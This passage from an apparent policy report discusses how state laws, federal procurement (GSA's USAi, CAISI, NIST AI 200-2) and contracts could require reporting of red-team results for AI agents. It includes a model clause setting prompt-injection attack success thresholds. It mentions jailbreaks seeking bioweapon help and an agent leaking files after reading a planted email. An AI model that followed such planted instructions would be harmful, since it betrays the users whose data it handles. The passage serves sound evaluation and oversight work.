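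All three state laws concern catastrophic risks, which the Illinois law defines partly as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. A test of whether jailbreaks can extract help with a biological weapon fits this definition. Most prompt injection results fall outside these laws because the harm being tested is usually smaller, such as an agent leaking one customer's files after reading a planted email.

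Colorado's new law on automated decisions covers more ordinary products. From January 2027, developers must tell the companies that use their systems about those systems' limitations. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that the state has dropped a legal defence for companies that followed a recognised framework and fixed violations they found through methods such as red teaming. This gives Colorado developers one less reason to look for weaknesses.

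### What government buyers ask for

A buyer can ask for more than the law requires. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try AI systems. According to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026), more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

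CAISI agreed in March 2026 to help GSA evaluate the systems on this platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the partners will write guidelines on how to test systems before deployment and provide tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA also promises checklists that other agencies can use. Neither announcement mentions repeated attempts, intervals or results by category, and the agreement doesn't require anything of suppliers. The guidelines could still have a large effect, because suppliers would have a reason to produce any figures included in the checklists.

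Purchasing rules could also be based on NIST's draft AI 200-2, which NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own objectives. The organisation decides what it wants to know, builds the test, runs it and interprets the results. NIST published the draft in August and took comments until 6 October.

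The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, considers a strength. Before relying on a vendor's results, Marks, a risk consultant, would ask what the test was meant to find out, why the tester chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what the tester left out. The last question is a good way to find surfaces that were not tested. But a vendor could answer all four questions without giving the number of attempts, so a buyer should ask for that separately.

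Existing checklists tend to ask whether a test took place. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the US Defense Department's toolkit for responsible AI, asks whether anyone has tested the system for robustness against "adversarial attack". A supplier could truthfully answer yes even if every attack in the test succeeded.

It is hard to find public contracts or tender questionnaires that ask for attack success by category or by number of attempts. One obstacle to such requests is the lack of shared names for attack families. NIST (2026) released a new draft of its attack taxonomy in November, with an index of attacks on agents, and intends it to inform other standards. A buyer could use such an index to specify attack families in a tender, so that suppliers would at least report results for the same families.

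### A contract with a 5% ceiling

Suppose a contract for an AI agent requires an attack success rate of no more than 5%, without defining the term. The supplier and the buyer then apply it to the invented test:

| Meaning of "attack success rate" | Result | Against the 5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the five families | 2% | Passes |
| All attempts pooled | 8% | Fails |
| Worst family | 33% | Fails |
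| Pooled, with family E left out | 1.75% | Passes |
| Any-of-10 rate | 10% to 34% | Fails |

The supplier could claim to have met the contract, and the buyer could claim a breach, from the same 1,000 verdicts.

Agreeing on the pooled rate wouldn't end the dispute, because the supplier could argue that 8% in one test doesn't prove a true rate above 5%. If every goal within a family is equally hard, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true rate is about 6.7%, and the argument fails. If each family's successes come from as few goals as possible, the bound is about 4.2%, and the supplier has a point. The contract therefore has to fix the interval as well as the rate. A fuller clause might read:

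1. A tester appointed by the buyer tests the version, settings and safeguards that the supplier will deliver.
2. The attacker can put text in any email or web page that the agent reads, and uses the techniques in Annex 1, which describes attack families A to E.
3. The tester writes 100 new goals for each family and doesn't show them to the supplier before the test.
4. The tester makes ten attempts at every goal, even after a success, with the same attack text and a new session each time. The tester repeats any attempt that ends in a technical error and reports how many did.
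5. The judge model in Annex 2 labels every attempt. Two people then read all the attempts it labels as successes and 100 randomly chosen others from each family, and a third person settles disagreements. The tester removes false successes from the count and adds an estimate of missed ones.
6. "Attack success rate" means the share of attempts that succeed at each goal, averaged over the goals in each family and then over the five families with equal weight.
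7. The system passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on this rate is below 5% and the measured rate in every family is below 10%. The tester calculates the bound from the averages for each goal, and allows for the uncertainty in step 5.
8. The first complete test counts. After a failure, the supplier can have another test, with new goals, only after changing the system.
9. The tester gives both parties the verdict on every attempt and the any-of-10 rate for each family.
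10. The tester repeats the test, with new goals, whenever the supplier changes the model or its safeguards.

The interval in step 7 determines who bears the risk of an unlucky test. With 500 goals, and equal variance between and within goals, a system passes if its measured rate is about 3.9% or less, ignoring the judge's errors. A system with a true rate of 3% would pass about 95% of the time, but one with a true rate of 4.5%, still below the 5% ceiling, would pass only about 20% of the time. The supplier might prefer a clause requiring the buyer to show that the lower bound is above 5%. The same test would then find a breach only if the measured rate was above about 6.3%.

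Step 8 prevents a supplier from repeating the test until it passes. If an unacceptable system has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

The test would take 5,000 attempts. At eight cents each, the rate in the email challenge described earlier, the attempts would cost about $400. Paying people to write 500 goals and read several hundred responses would cost far more. A small buyer might not be able to afford the test, which is a reason for agencies or trade associations to share one.

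The clause still suits only some buyers. A system with a measured rate of 3.9% could have let the attacker achieve as many as 39% of the goals at least once in ten attempts. A buyer whose agent reads a public inbox should therefore set the ceiling on the any-of-10 rate. Equal weights would also be wrong for an agent that rarely encounters some of the five families.

### Whether rules should prescribe the statistics

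The 5% contract illustrates the case for prescribing statistics in law. If a rule doesn't specify the calculation, the party being tested can choose it after seeing the results. Large buyers can negotiate a ten-part clause, but most customers have to accept the supplier's figure. Testers also don't reliably choose good methods on their own. According to Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST found that common practice often fails to quantify uncertainty adequately.

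Financial regulators have prescribed this kind of calculation for decades, and their experience shows that a fixed statistic can be enforceable yet miss the most important part of the risk for years. Under rules that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision introduced in 1996, a bank estimates a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, then counts how often it did so over about 250 trading days. Up to four such days is acceptable, and ten or more put the bank's model in a red zone. Supervisors can apply the rule to any bank without arguing about the method. But the estimate does not reflect how large the losses are on the worst days, and the committee later replaced it with another measure for setting capital.

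Critics of prescriptive rules have the same worry about AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, though they also warn that delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts open AI models, praised NIST for avoiding "prescriptive methods in a rapidly evolving field". NIST is also still developing parts of its own measurement work, including how to capture measurement uncertainty, according to its report on a pilot evaluation that combined model testing, red teaming and field testing.

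A prescribed figure also becomes a target. Marks notes that the AI 200-2 draft discusses Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it. If a law capped the any-of-10 rate (how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds) for five named attack families, developers could train against those families, and the rate would fall even if a sixth family remained just as effective. A legal minimum of ten attempts could become the usual number, even for open models, which an attacker can try thousands of times.

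Standards bodies can revise a document faster than a legislature can amend a law, and auditors can adapt a test to the product. But if a standard lets each organisation define its own requirements, a law that defers to it and an auditor who applies it may end up accepting whatever calculation the developer picked. NIST is preparing a draft on AI testing for standards bodies to take up, and it describes a general framework of this kind. Standards can also be slow. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems partly because the supporting technical standards weren't ready.

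Most of the objections are to fixed methods and pass marks, and they apply much less to a duty to disclose. A rule could require reports to give the number of goals, attempts and successes in each category, and to describe the attacker, the stopping rule, the safeguards and the judge's measured error rates. Testers could still use whatever method suited the product, and readers could recalculate the result. Developers would gain little by training a model to satisfy such a rule, because it sets no target score. If a breakdown would help attackers, the developer could file it with the regulator and publish only the totals.

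Regulators may be able to ask for repeated runs and per-category results without a new law. The AI Office can already request more samples under the Code of Practice. New York's Department of Financial Services sets the quarterly deadlines for internal risk summaries through guidance, according to National Law Review. It could set a format for test results the same way, if its powers extend that far.
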